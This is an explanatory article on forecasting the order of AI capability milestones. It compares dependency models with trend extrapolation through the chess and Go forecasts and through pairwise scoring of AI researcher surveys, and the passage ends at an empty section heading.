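# Forecasting the order of AI capability milestones: dependency models and trend extrapolation

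## What the two methods are and how to score them

Forecasting the order of AI capability milestones means predicting the order in which AI systems will gain abilities, and roughly when. Governments, AI companies and outside researchers do this mostly because preparation takes time. A regulator who expects AI to find software flaws well before it can repair them will plan differently from one who expects the reverse. Forecasters use two main methods. Some build dependency models, working out which abilities must come before others. Others extrapolate trends by measuring progress on a scale, fitting a line to the measurements and reading off the date when the line crosses a level they care about. Many forecasters combine the two, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which method made a forecast accurate.

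### Milestones, prerequisites and trends

A milestone is a stated AI capability whose arrival someone can date, such as "An AI system fixes 90% of the bugs in a published collection." "AI understands software" is too vague to count, because reasonable people could disagree about whether it had happened.

A capability is a hard prerequisite for a later milestone if the milestone cannot be reached without it, and a soft prerequisite if it only makes reaching the milestone much likelier. For example, an AI must be able to write code that runs before it can repair a bug by writing new code, so that prerequisite is hard. Being able to run a repair and read the error messages is a soft prerequisite, because it helps a coding system a great deal, but a good enough system could get the repair right without doing so. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, draw such relations as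 arrows between milestones. At a minimum, an arrow from A to B means that progress on A will allow further progress on B. A stricter arrow means that B requires A.

A dependency model is a forecast based on stated relations of this kind. For example, someone has a dependency model of programming if they expect AI to write single functions, then repair large programs, then maintain a whole application, because each job contains the one before it. Dependency models typically don't include dates, and Cremer and Whittlestone left timescales to future work. The order is also often only partial. If no path of arrows leads from one milestone to another, the model doesn't specify which comes first.

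Trend extrapolation extends a line or curve fitted to past measurements to a future date or threshold. A simple version is to plot the share of those bugs that the best system fixed each year and extend the line to 90%. If a quantity grows exponentially with doubling time d, the wait for it to rise from its present level h to a threshold H is d × log₂(H/h). Suppose the best systems complete tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, and that this figure doubles every seven months. Tasks of 160 hours are four doublings away, so the wait is 28 months. If the doubling time is actually four months, the wait is 16 months.

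A trend therefore gives a date for every threshold on its scale, and the dates put the thresholds in order. That order adds little information, because any rising curve reaches 40-hour tasks before 160-hour tasks. The trend gives neither dates nor an order for milestones off its scale. Analysts can widen the scale by merging tests, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did. The paper placed models on a single capability scale, found the best ones improving by 0.55 units a year, and extended the line to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. It called the extrapolation naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend. Someone also still has to work out what an AI with a score of 4.4 can do.

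The shape of the curve is also an assumption. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, extended an exponential to the date when AI would complete tasks that take a person a month of work (167 hours). They warned that real forecasts would have larger errors than their calculation showed. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) replaces the single exponential with two components, one for base models and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem at length before answering. Growth in each component eventually slows, so the combined curve levels off in the near future, while METR's keeps getting steeper. Forecasts based on much the same history can therefore differ widely. Extrapolation in general assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a stall, as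 Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND.

Trend extrapolation also needs an existing trend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that trends are often the more reliable guide for tasks AI already does at some minimal level, but a poor guide for tasks it cannot do at all. Erdil cites a 2016 magazine table of what AI could then do. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, so a forecaster in 2016 would have had no trend to extend for any of them. For such tasks, Erdil prefers to estimate difficulty from first principles, such as the computing power of the human brain and the supply of training data. Like a dependency model, this approach lets a forecaster say something about a milestone that has no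 trend yet.

### A predictable order without a dependency

Even if A reliably arrives before B, we can't conclude that B needed A, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a forecaster expects A in 2 years and B in 3, each with a standard deviation of 1 year, and uses normal (bell-shaped) distributions for both. The expected gap is 1 year. The standard deviation of the gap is

a = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B),

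where σ_A and σ_B are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the degree to which A and B run early or late together. Dividing the expected gap by a and looking up the result in a normal table gives the probability that A comes first.

If the errors are independent, a is 1.41 years, the expected gap is 0.71 standard deviations, and A comes first with probability 0.76. If the errors instead correlate at 0.8, because both milestones depend on general progress in AI, a falls to 0.63 years and the probability rises to 0.94. Faster or slower progress shifts both dates in the same direction, so the one-year gap between them mostly remains. Researchers have since measured a common capability factor of this sort in language models. If A is a hard prerequisite of B, the probability is 1 by definition.

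| Relation between A and B | Probability that A comes first | Expected wait for B, if A takes 3 years instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.76 | 3.0 years |
| Errors correlate at 0.8 | 0.94 | 3.8 years |
| A is a hard prerequisite and B follows a year later | 1 | 4.0 years |

In practice, 0.94 and 1 are hard to tell apart, because an observer would need about a dozen independent pairs like this one to have a better-than-even chance of seeing a reversal. Watching how B's date moves when A slips doesn't help much either, as the last column shows. A delay that affected only A would separate the two explanations, but such delays are rare. If every laboratory stopped working on A while the rest of AI carried on, B would have to wait if it needed A, but would arrive first if the two only shared the same general progress.

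A predictable order does not prove a dependency, because a forecaster who knows nothing about prerequisites can get most of an order right by ranking milestones by difficulty.

### Waiting for the last prerequisite

Dependencies affect dates because a milestone with several hard prerequisites can't be reached until the slowest of them has been met.

If two independent prerequisites each have an expected arrival in 3 years, with a standard deviation of 2 years, the expected arrival of the later one is about 4.1 years away. Each has an even chance of arriving within 3 years, so the chance that both have arrived by then is only one in four. For two independent, identical normal errors with standard deviation σ, the expected value of the larger is σ/√π, which here adds 2/√π, or 1.13 years. *Robust Local Search for Solving RCPSP/max with Durational Uncertainty* (2014) uses this result, which Clark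 published in 1961, to estimate when a job that must wait for two others can start. A third prerequisite like the first two raises the expected wait to 4.7 years. Any work that remains once the prerequisites exist adds to that time.

Project managers call this merge bias. The US Government Accountability Office's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and with a third such test, the chance that all three do is 22%. One milestone in a Coast Guard shipbuilding schedule had 57 converging predecessors.

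Correlation between the two prerequisites shortens the expected delay. Clark's general formula, which *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) restates, contains the same quantity a as the calculation of order above. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected delay drops from 1.13 years to about half a year. A forecaster who treats prerequisites as independent when general progress drives them all will therefore put the milestone too late. A forecast that multiplies probabilities along a chain of steps can be wrong for the same reason, unless each probability is conditional on the steps before it.

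Alternative routes make the expected arrival earlier instead of later. If either of the two capabilities is enough, the milestone depends only on whichever comes first, which is expected in 1.9 years when the errors are independent. This is why Cremer and Whittlestone look for bottlenecks, milestones that block the way to later ones when no other pathway exists. In this example, mistaking one of the two routes for the only one would change the forecast from 1.9 years to 3.

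The normal distribution is a convenient assumption. With a mean of 3 years and a standard deviation of 2, it gives about a one-in-fifteen chance that the capability has already arrived. Real delays also tend to have a long tail on the late side, so the exact figures matter less than their direction.

### Three measures of accuracy

Date error, the simplest measure, is the forecast date minus the arrival date. Its sign matters because a forecaster whose dates are always too late has a different problem from one whose errors go in both directions. Lead time matters too, since a one-year error is poor on a question that resolves in eighteen months but excellent on one that takes twenty years. When a milestone has not arrived, the error is only partly known. If a milestone forecast for 2024 has not arrived by the end of 2026, the forecast was at least two years early. Leaving out such cases makes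 forecasters who expected milestones too soon look more accurate than they were.

When forecasters give probabilities, the natural measure is the probability they gave to what happened. Two common scores are the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and the logarithmic score, which takes −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better on both. Someone who gave 0.94 to "A before B" gets a Brier score of 0.004 if A comes first and 0.88 if B does. Someone who gave 0.76 gets 0.06 or 0.58, and always saying 0.5 scores 0.25. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A dependency model that calls A a hard prerequisite of B in effect gives "A before B" a probability of 1, so its logarithmic score is infinite if B arrives first.

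The pairwise order score is the share of milestone pairs that a forecast put in the order in which they arrived, regardless of dates. For example, if the forecast was A, B, C, D and the milestones arrived in the order B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs are right and the score is 0.83. Random guessing averages 0.5. A pair can be scored once at least one of its milestones has arrived, because that settles their order.

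A forecast can have a perfect order score and still get the dates badly wrong. If it predicts 2030, 2040 and 2050 for three milestones that arrive in 2022, 2023 and 2024, the order is right but the dates are off by 8, 17 and 26 years. Easy pairs, such as school arithmetic before research mathematics, also inflate the order score. Ten milestones make 45 pairs, but the pairs overlap, and one badly misplaced milestone can make nine of them wrong, so they provide much less evidence than 45 separate questions would. A score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what a simple ranking by difficulty would have scored on the same list.

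### Why clean tests are rare

A clean test of a method would need enough forecasts to average out luck, all using only that method and predicting milestones clear enough to date. Hardly any forecasts use only one method. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ operations a second, extended Moore's law (the long-running growth in the power of computer chips), and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Erdil classifies this as first-principles reasoning, but it also combines a prerequisite, enough computing power, with a trend that dates it. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, the forecast may have been right because of the chip trend, because of the claim about the brain, or for some other reason.

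Vague targets do as much damage. Costa (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a dated forecast needs a precise target, a measured quantity to extrapolate, and a rule for deciding when the threshold has been crossed. The public record often lacks the measurements. Of the 62 AI systems Costa audited, only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. One METR programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so a flaw in its tasks would affect most of the evidence.

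The tests used to measure AI progress also change. Costa compared seven systems on the old and new versions of METR's test and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. This estimate is very uncertain, partly because it rests on only seven systems. If it is right, a doubling time of seven months on the old version would be under six months on the new one, even though the AI systems are the same. That difference could make the same forecast look right or wrong, depending on which version the scorer used.

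Forecasts are also hard to score because few outcomes are known. Much of the forecasting effort has gone into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a track record on an event that has not happened. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed.

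Costa recommends frozen backtests, in which an analyst fixes the method and the data as of some past date, then uses proper scoring rules to compare the forecasts with what happened next. Sarma and colleagues want regular tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would produce results quickly, though they caution that skill on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Short-term questions also favor trend extrapolation, because a trend has little time to change in six months, while a dependency model is most useful for milestones that are further off and have no curve to extend.

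## Chess and Go: a supposed prerequisite against a rating trend

Chess comes closer than most milestones to a clean test because two well-known writers used different methods to forecast a computer's victory over the best human player. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, reasoned from a prerequisite and expected that a computer would need general intelligence to win. Ray Kurzweil reasoned from a trend and expected the victory before 2000. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997.

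### Two forecasts of a chess champion

Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) contains ten speculations about the future of AI, including one on whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone. His answer, which Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, begins with "No." He wrote that programs might come to beat anyone, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

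Hofstadter's argument has two steps. First, a chess program that can beat everyone must be able to "jump out of the system", which means to stop following a procedure and look at it from outside. Second, a program that can do this will not stay confined to chess. The forecast depends on the first step, which claims a hard prerequisite. Hofstadter gave no date and called his speculations personal opinions that might change, so it would be harsh to score him as if he had given the forecast a probability of 1.

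Kurzweil made his forecast in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). In *The virtual book revisited*, a 1993 column he republished in 2024, he recalled predicting that a computer would be world champion by the end of the decade and listed the ratings that made this plausible. In 1990 the leading program, HiTech, was rated 2400 and the human champion 2800. By early 1993 a newer machine from Carnegie Mellon University had reached 2600.

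### Turning ratings into a date

These are Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from past results. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. A machine that plays enough games against rated people therefore gets a rating on the human scale. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* cites ratings of about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional.

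A forecaster can estimate a date by extending the trend in the best machine's rating until it meets the champion's. *Figure from ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998) charts a climb in machine ratings from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. At that pace, a program rated 2400 at the start of 1990 would reach the champion's 2800 after 8.7 years, in late 1998, the year people usually give for Kurzweil's forecast. Kurzweil's own two machine ratings give a steeper line, about 67 points a year, which reaches 2800 in early 1996. The match that Deep Blue won fell between the two dates.

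Some of that precision is luck, because the machine has only an even chance where the lines cross. At 46 points a year, it takes more than four years to go from 100 points below the champion (an expected score of 0.36) to 100 points above (0.64), and a short match at any time during that period could go either way. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4 games to 2 in February 1996 and won the rematch by 3½ to 2½.

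Forecasts based on judgement alone missed by more, some too early and some too late. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years (Norvig, 2011, *The Machine Age*). That would have required a gain of about 200 rating points a year, more than four times the pace that followed. Kasparov instead underestimated progress. Asked whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, as its designers recount in *Gary K.Kasparov*.

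Chess ratings were also an unusually good series to extrapolate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the best program's rating on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The largest notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years. Kurzweil had no such series for some of his other forecasts. In the same 1993 column, he repeats his prediction that electronic books would make paper ones obsolete by the end of the decade, but then explains that an obsolete technology can stay in use for a long time, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a miss.

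The chess forecast drew on a prerequisite as well as the rating trend. Kurzweil later said that the book had considered how many moves ahead a machine must look to play like a world champion, and that he had a model of how fast computing power was growing. He and Hofstadter both had a view of what champion-level chess required, but Kurzweil's requirement was looking further ahead, which engineers could improve each year as computing power grew.

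### How Deep Blue did without general intelligence

For each legal move, Deep Blue considered the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on for six or more steps. It scored each resulting position and picked the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would also play well. Deep Blue could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov could weigh a few dozen before moving, according to a magazine profile quoted in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013).

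A typical chess position offers around 35 legal moves, so there are about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, ways to play the next six steps. A machine that explores 330 million a second gets through them in under six seconds. Good programs also skip lines that cannot change the decision, which lets them look much further ahead. Moravec attributes the forty-year climb in ratings mainly to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore, and also to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. That increase is about 23 doublings, so if it accounted for the whole 1,900-point climb, each doubling added about 80 points. The true figure is lower because the other improvements also helped.

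Deep Blue won the chess title with far less computing power than Moravec thought a mind would need. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* he rates its special chips as equal to a general-purpose computer running 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second), and estimates that matching human behaviour overall would take 100 million. He extrapolated the brain figure roughly from the retina, but even if it is several times too high, Deep Blue still used less computing power than matching human behaviour would require.

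Davis, writing between the two matches, describes Deep Blue as a narrow system that had no idea of strategies or tactics, could not learn, and could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?" Hofstadter conceded much of this in February 1996. He said he used to think chess required thought but now realised it did not, and that a machine could bypass deep thinking much as people can fly without flapping wings. Programs that could chat about poetry arrived about 25 years after Deep Blue.

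### Go: expert doubt and an uneven trend

Deep Blue's method does not carry over to Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. A typical position offers about 250 moves, so there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences of six moves, which would have taken Deep Blue more than eight days to search. Nobody had found a good formula for scoring a Go position either. The leading programs before 2016 mostly used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves and judges them by quickly playing out many games.

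The rating data for Go programs are worse than those for chess programs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* includes a warning from the programmer David Fotland that the early data are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments. Analysts had to infer strength from handicap games, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* describes games in 1997 in which three trainee professionals each gave a program 11 stones, and two of them lost. The site converts this result to a rank of about 6 kyu, that of a middling amateur. By January 2016, an experimental version of the program Zen had briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS Go server, about twelve ranks higher.

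That same month DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, in all five formal games. Many commentators said that experts had thought this was a decade away. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, checked that claim just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and found the evidence for it weak. Rémi Coulom, who designed the program Crazy Stone, had told *Wired* that it would take about another decade. But Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, had told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Nobody had rigorously surveyed experts.

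In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the past progress of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by 4 games to 1 in March 2016, so the forecast was about a year early. This doesn't clearly support the method, because the forecast's accuracy may have depended on when he made it. Progress on the KGS Go server slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015.

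### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

The president of the British Go Association called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage replies that much of the jump came from hardware. AlphaGo combined tree search with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who was winning. DeepMind tested it on hardware ranging from one machine to a large cluster. The table compares these versions with earlier programs, using figures from Brundage and, for the Fan Hui match, from computer-go.info. CPUs are general-purpose processors, and GPUs are chips suited to neural networks.

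| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly under 48 | 0 | High amateur |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3, largest version | 8 | 64 | 5 dan on KGS |
| AlphaGo, smallest version tested | 48 | 1 | Slightly above Crazy Stone, Elo about 2200 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | Low professional |
| AlphaGo, largest version tested | 1,920 | 280 | Elo well over 3000 |

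Hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional level, a gain of more than 800 points. A player with an 800-point lead expects to score 0.99 per game. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, far more than earlier Go programs, and a large collection of human games to learn from. Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) notes that AlphaGo used much more hardware and data than its predecessors. Other Go programs were already improving too. Zen's brief rise to 7 dan reportedly came from adding neural networks, and Facebook's program, which also used them, had gained two or three dan within months. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, and that nobody can say whether it beat a trend properly adjusted for computing power, data and effort.

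AlphaGo Zero complicates the hardware explanation because better methods clearly contributed a lot to its success. In October 2017, it beat its predecessor, AlphaGo, 100 games to 0 after three days of training and with less computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). However, its training still used so much computing power that some analysts exclude it when they fit a trend to the computing power used to train AI systems in those years.

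The adjustment explains why forecasters were surprised, but the result was still a surprise, because the milestone was beating the best human on any hardware and at any cost. Anyone who extrapolated from the ratings of programs that hobbyists and small teams ran on modest machines was also assuming, usually without saying so, that no rich company would take an interest. To date the milestone correctly, they also needed to forecast spending.

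Brundage made a small forecast of this kind himself by plotting AlphaGo's rating against the number of GPUs and extending the line from 2 seconds of thinking per move to the equivalent of 5 minutes. The line reached a rating of about 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's level. AlphaGo beat Lee the following week, which fits the forecast, but DeepMind had also spent months improving the program, so the win does not show that the line was right.

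### Any other route is enough

A claim that a milestone has a hard prerequisite applies to every possible route to that milestone, so a single route that works without the prerequisite refutes it. Hofstadter was describing, perhaps accurately, how strong human players think, but a machine could win without thinking that way. Human and machine difficulty differ in much the same way on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines.

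A forecaster can be right to doubt each alternative route to a milestone and still be wrong to rule them all out. If ten routes each have an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The forecaster may also overlook some routes. Extrapolating a rating trend is less prone to these mistakes, because the trend tracks the strength of the best program, whatever method it uses.

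Defenders of dependency models can reasonably reply that Hofstadter got one dependency wrong, while others in the same history held up. Deep Blue's method needed very fast search. Brundage judges that AlphaGo's algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman player on the hardware of ten or twenty years earlier. In Go, where exhaustive search was infeasible, programs needed a better way to evaluate positions, and a champion-level program appeared soon after neural networks provided one. These claims concern what a particular method needs, so they are easier to defend than a claim about every method.

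Davis offers a different defence, arguing that Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step outside the game, work out where Deep Blue was weak and exploit it, which is the ability Hofstadter had stressed. Davis expected a later program to overcome this advantage within chess, and the next version of Deep Blue did. If he is right, abstraction greatly helps a reasoner and may be essential for other things, but it is not required for winning at chess.

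Hofstadter's prerequisite might still hold for a different milestone. In a later profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says that Deep Blue's success does not show how people play chess. A program that understood a chessboard as Kasparov does might well need general intelligence. But no rating measures that understanding, so Kurzweil's method could not have predicted when a program would reach it, and the 1979 question was whether a program could beat anyone.

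Even the more careful claims about which methods are necessary can turn out to be wrong. In March 2016, Brundage wrote that nobody could yet tell how much AlphaGo's strength depended on its collection of human games. A forecaster might reasonably have listed such a collection as a prerequisite for superhuman Go, but nineteen months later AlphaGo Zero reached that level by learning entirely from games against itself.

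## Researcher surveys: the predicted order of tasks and the order that followed

Surveys of AI researchers can show whether anyone foresaw the order of milestones because they collect predicted dates for dozens of tasks, whereas the chess and Go forecasts each concerned a single milestone. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran such surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents gave dates without reasons, so nobody knows who was thinking about prerequisites, who was extending a trend and who was guessing. But the dates imply an order, and AI has since done enough of the tasks to compare that order with the actual one.

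### Respondents and tasks

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 people and 352 answered, according to the blog Slate Star Codex. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. In 2023 the project expanded from two publication venues to six, and 2,778 people responded, 15% of those it contacted. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, from 2024.

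The project paid respondents $50 in 2023 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid drawing replies mainly from people with strong views on AI risk. The sample still leaned slightly towards junior academics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. Respondents were experts in AI but mostly amateurs at forecasting it, and only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive.

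The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, 32 of them repeated from 2022. Each respondent estimated when four of the tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so each task received about 250 estimates. Many of the task descriptions are precise. One requires a robot to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Another requires an AI to find and fix a vulnerability in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use, given one sentence of instructions and no further help. Other descriptions, such as writing a novel "good enough" for the *New York Times* bestseller list, are open to interpretation.

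### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve for each task. Half of them estimated the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability at fixed times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. AI Impacts then fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that starts at zero, to each person's three points. It averaged the fitted curves and found the year in which the average probability reached 50%.

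People usually call this year the median, but it comes from averaging the respondents' probabilities, not from taking the middle respondent's answer. If one researcher gives a task a 90% chance by 2033 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% and the combined date is 2033, although the first researcher expects the task well before then and the second well after.

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's points exactly but usually not all three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve raised to 99.98%. A more flexible curve barely changes the combined dates, while the form of the question has a much larger effect. For machines that outperform people at every task, the answers of respondents who saw fixed probabilities implied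 a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who saw fixed years. AI Impacts assigned the two forms at random, so the groups should have held similar views. It gives the forms equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

### Fifteen tasks and their arrival dates

The table compares the 2023 forecasts with the first public demonstration of each task. Grace, Stewart and colleagues give dates for some tasks and plot the others in order. For the plotted tasks, "by 2033" means only that the combined forecast date fell within ten years. The "by 2030" entries come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, which gives forecast dates before 2030 for a Top 40 song and a bestseller. The rankings exclude whole occupations.

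| Task | Place in predicted order, of 39 | Predicted | Arrived | Event counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 1 | By 2028 | 2021 | OpenAI's Codex |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2 | By 2028 | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 5 | By 2028 | 2019 | Pluribus beat leading professionals |
| Build a website that takes payments | 14 | By 2028 | 2025 | Coding agents such as Claude Code |
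| Fine-tune an open language model | 18 | By 2028 | 2025 | Coding agents |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 20 | By 2030 | Not clearly met | |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 22 | By 2030 | 2020 | DeepMind's Agent57 |
| Fold laundry like a store employee | 24 | By 2030 | Not clearly met | |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 26 | By 2030 | Not clearly met | |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 30 | By 2033 | 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
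| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 31 | By 2033 | 2026 | A robot beat the human half-marathon record in Beijing |
| Find and patch a security flaw | 33 | By 2033 | 2025 | Finalists in a US government contest |
| Install the wiring in a house | 36 | 2040 | Not clearly met | |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 38 | 2045 | 2026 | Solutions to many open problems |
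| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 39 | 2050 | 2026 | Navier–Stokes |

The two hardest mathematical tasks have the largest date errors, 19 and 24 years. The forecast for the second, solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, became even later in the next survey. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that this survey, from December 2024, gave a date of about 2054. AI agents at OpenAI solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof in September 2026, 28 years before the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 panel in which some experts were more hopeful. A quarter of the panel gave such a solution an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%.

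Progress on most of the physical tasks has been slower. The 2016 respondents expected robots to be able to fold laundry by about 2022. Robots have folded clothes in public since 2024, but generally more slowly than a store employee, and the survey's standard includes speed. No robot is publicly known to have wired a house, or to be able to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, another of the survey's tasks. A humanoid robot built by the phone maker Honor achieved the running task in April 2026, when it ran a half marathon in about 50 minutes. Its average pace was roughly 12 minutes for 5 km, faster than any person has run the distance.

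### The pairwise order score

Computing the score, the share of pairs in the right order, required several judgement calls:

- The fifteen tasks are mostly ones that somebody can date to a year. That leaves out vaguer tasks, such as providing telephone banking or giving good answers to unsettled questions.
- Arrival means a public demonstration. By the survey's definition a task became feasible up to a year earlier, but moving every date back by a year would leave the order unchanged.
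- Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, and the Beijing race was not 5 km. Both count, because the performance seems to exceed what the task requires.
- The theorem task also requires an AI to choose its own theorems and to succeed routinely. Counting it as met in 2026 is generous.
- Tasks marked "not clearly met" count as not having arrived. Pairs of such tasks drop out, and so do pairs of tasks that arrived in the same year.

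The fifteen tasks make 105 pairs. Six pairs contain two tasks that have not yet been achieved, and nine contain two tasks achieved in the same year, which leaves 90 pairs to score. The 2023 respondents put 65 of these in the right order, a score of 0.72.

AI had already done the Python, essay, poker and Atari tasks when the survey went out in October 2023. Placing a finished task before an unfinished one is little evidence of forecasting skill. The other eleven tasks give 40 scorable pairs, and respondents ordered 22 correctly, for a score of 0.55. Guessing would average 0.5.

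In 17 of the 18 wrong pairs, respondents placed a task AI has not yet achieved (the song, the laundry, the novel or the wiring) ahead of one it has. They correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which AI has achieved both tasks, and their one error there was placing the race before the security patch.

The result depends heavily on the creative tasks. In November 2025 an AI-made country song topped a Billboard sales chart, but that chart is much easier to top than the main one. Under the survey's wording, the novel only has to be good enough, and nobody has a fair way to test that.

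| Change to the judgement calls | Pairs right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 40 | 0.55 |
| The race does not count | 21 of 38 | 0.55 |
| AI met the laundry task in 2026 | 24 of 40 | 0.60 |
| AI has not met the theorem task | 23 of 38 | 0.61 |
| AI met the song and novel tasks in 2025 | 27 of 36 | 0.75 |

So the respondents did somewhere between slightly and clearly better than chance. Even 0.75 would be weak evidence of skill, because there are only eleven tasks and the pairs overlap.

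### Scorings of the 2016 forecasts

Published scorings have looked at dates instead of order, and the first was fairly favorable. Levermore (2023) judged that the 2016 respondents had expected 9 of their tasks to arrive by early 2023, and that 10 had arrived. Their forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.21, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive sooner by the same factor (0.29), so at that point their forecasts were neither much too slow nor much too fast overall.

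That verdict also depends on disputed judgements. Levermore first arrived at 0.19, then changed two judgements, which cut the gap to 0.25 by a third. One concerned beating the best human players at the strategy game StarCraft II using only video of the screen. The other concerned explaining a game-playing AI's moves to a layperson. A commenter would have counted the second as met, because Meta's Diplomacy program could negotiate with people and ChatGPT could explain its moves in chess, but admitted that ChatGPT had then started making impossible moves.

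Alexander (2023), in *Through a glass darkly*, contrasts the apparent accuracy of the 2016 survey with the 2022 rerun, in which respondents often misjudged tasks that AI had already done. The Atari row above shows the same problem in 2023. Respondents may not have followed progress outside their own specialty, but the question format also contributed. A respondent who was shown fixed years and knew that a task was finished could only answer 100% for all three years, the earliest of which was 2033, so readers can't distinguish a finished task from one expected in 2032 by those answers.

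The forecasts also did not improve steadily between surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) compares forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and the later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average shift was one year.

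### Every task, but not every occupation

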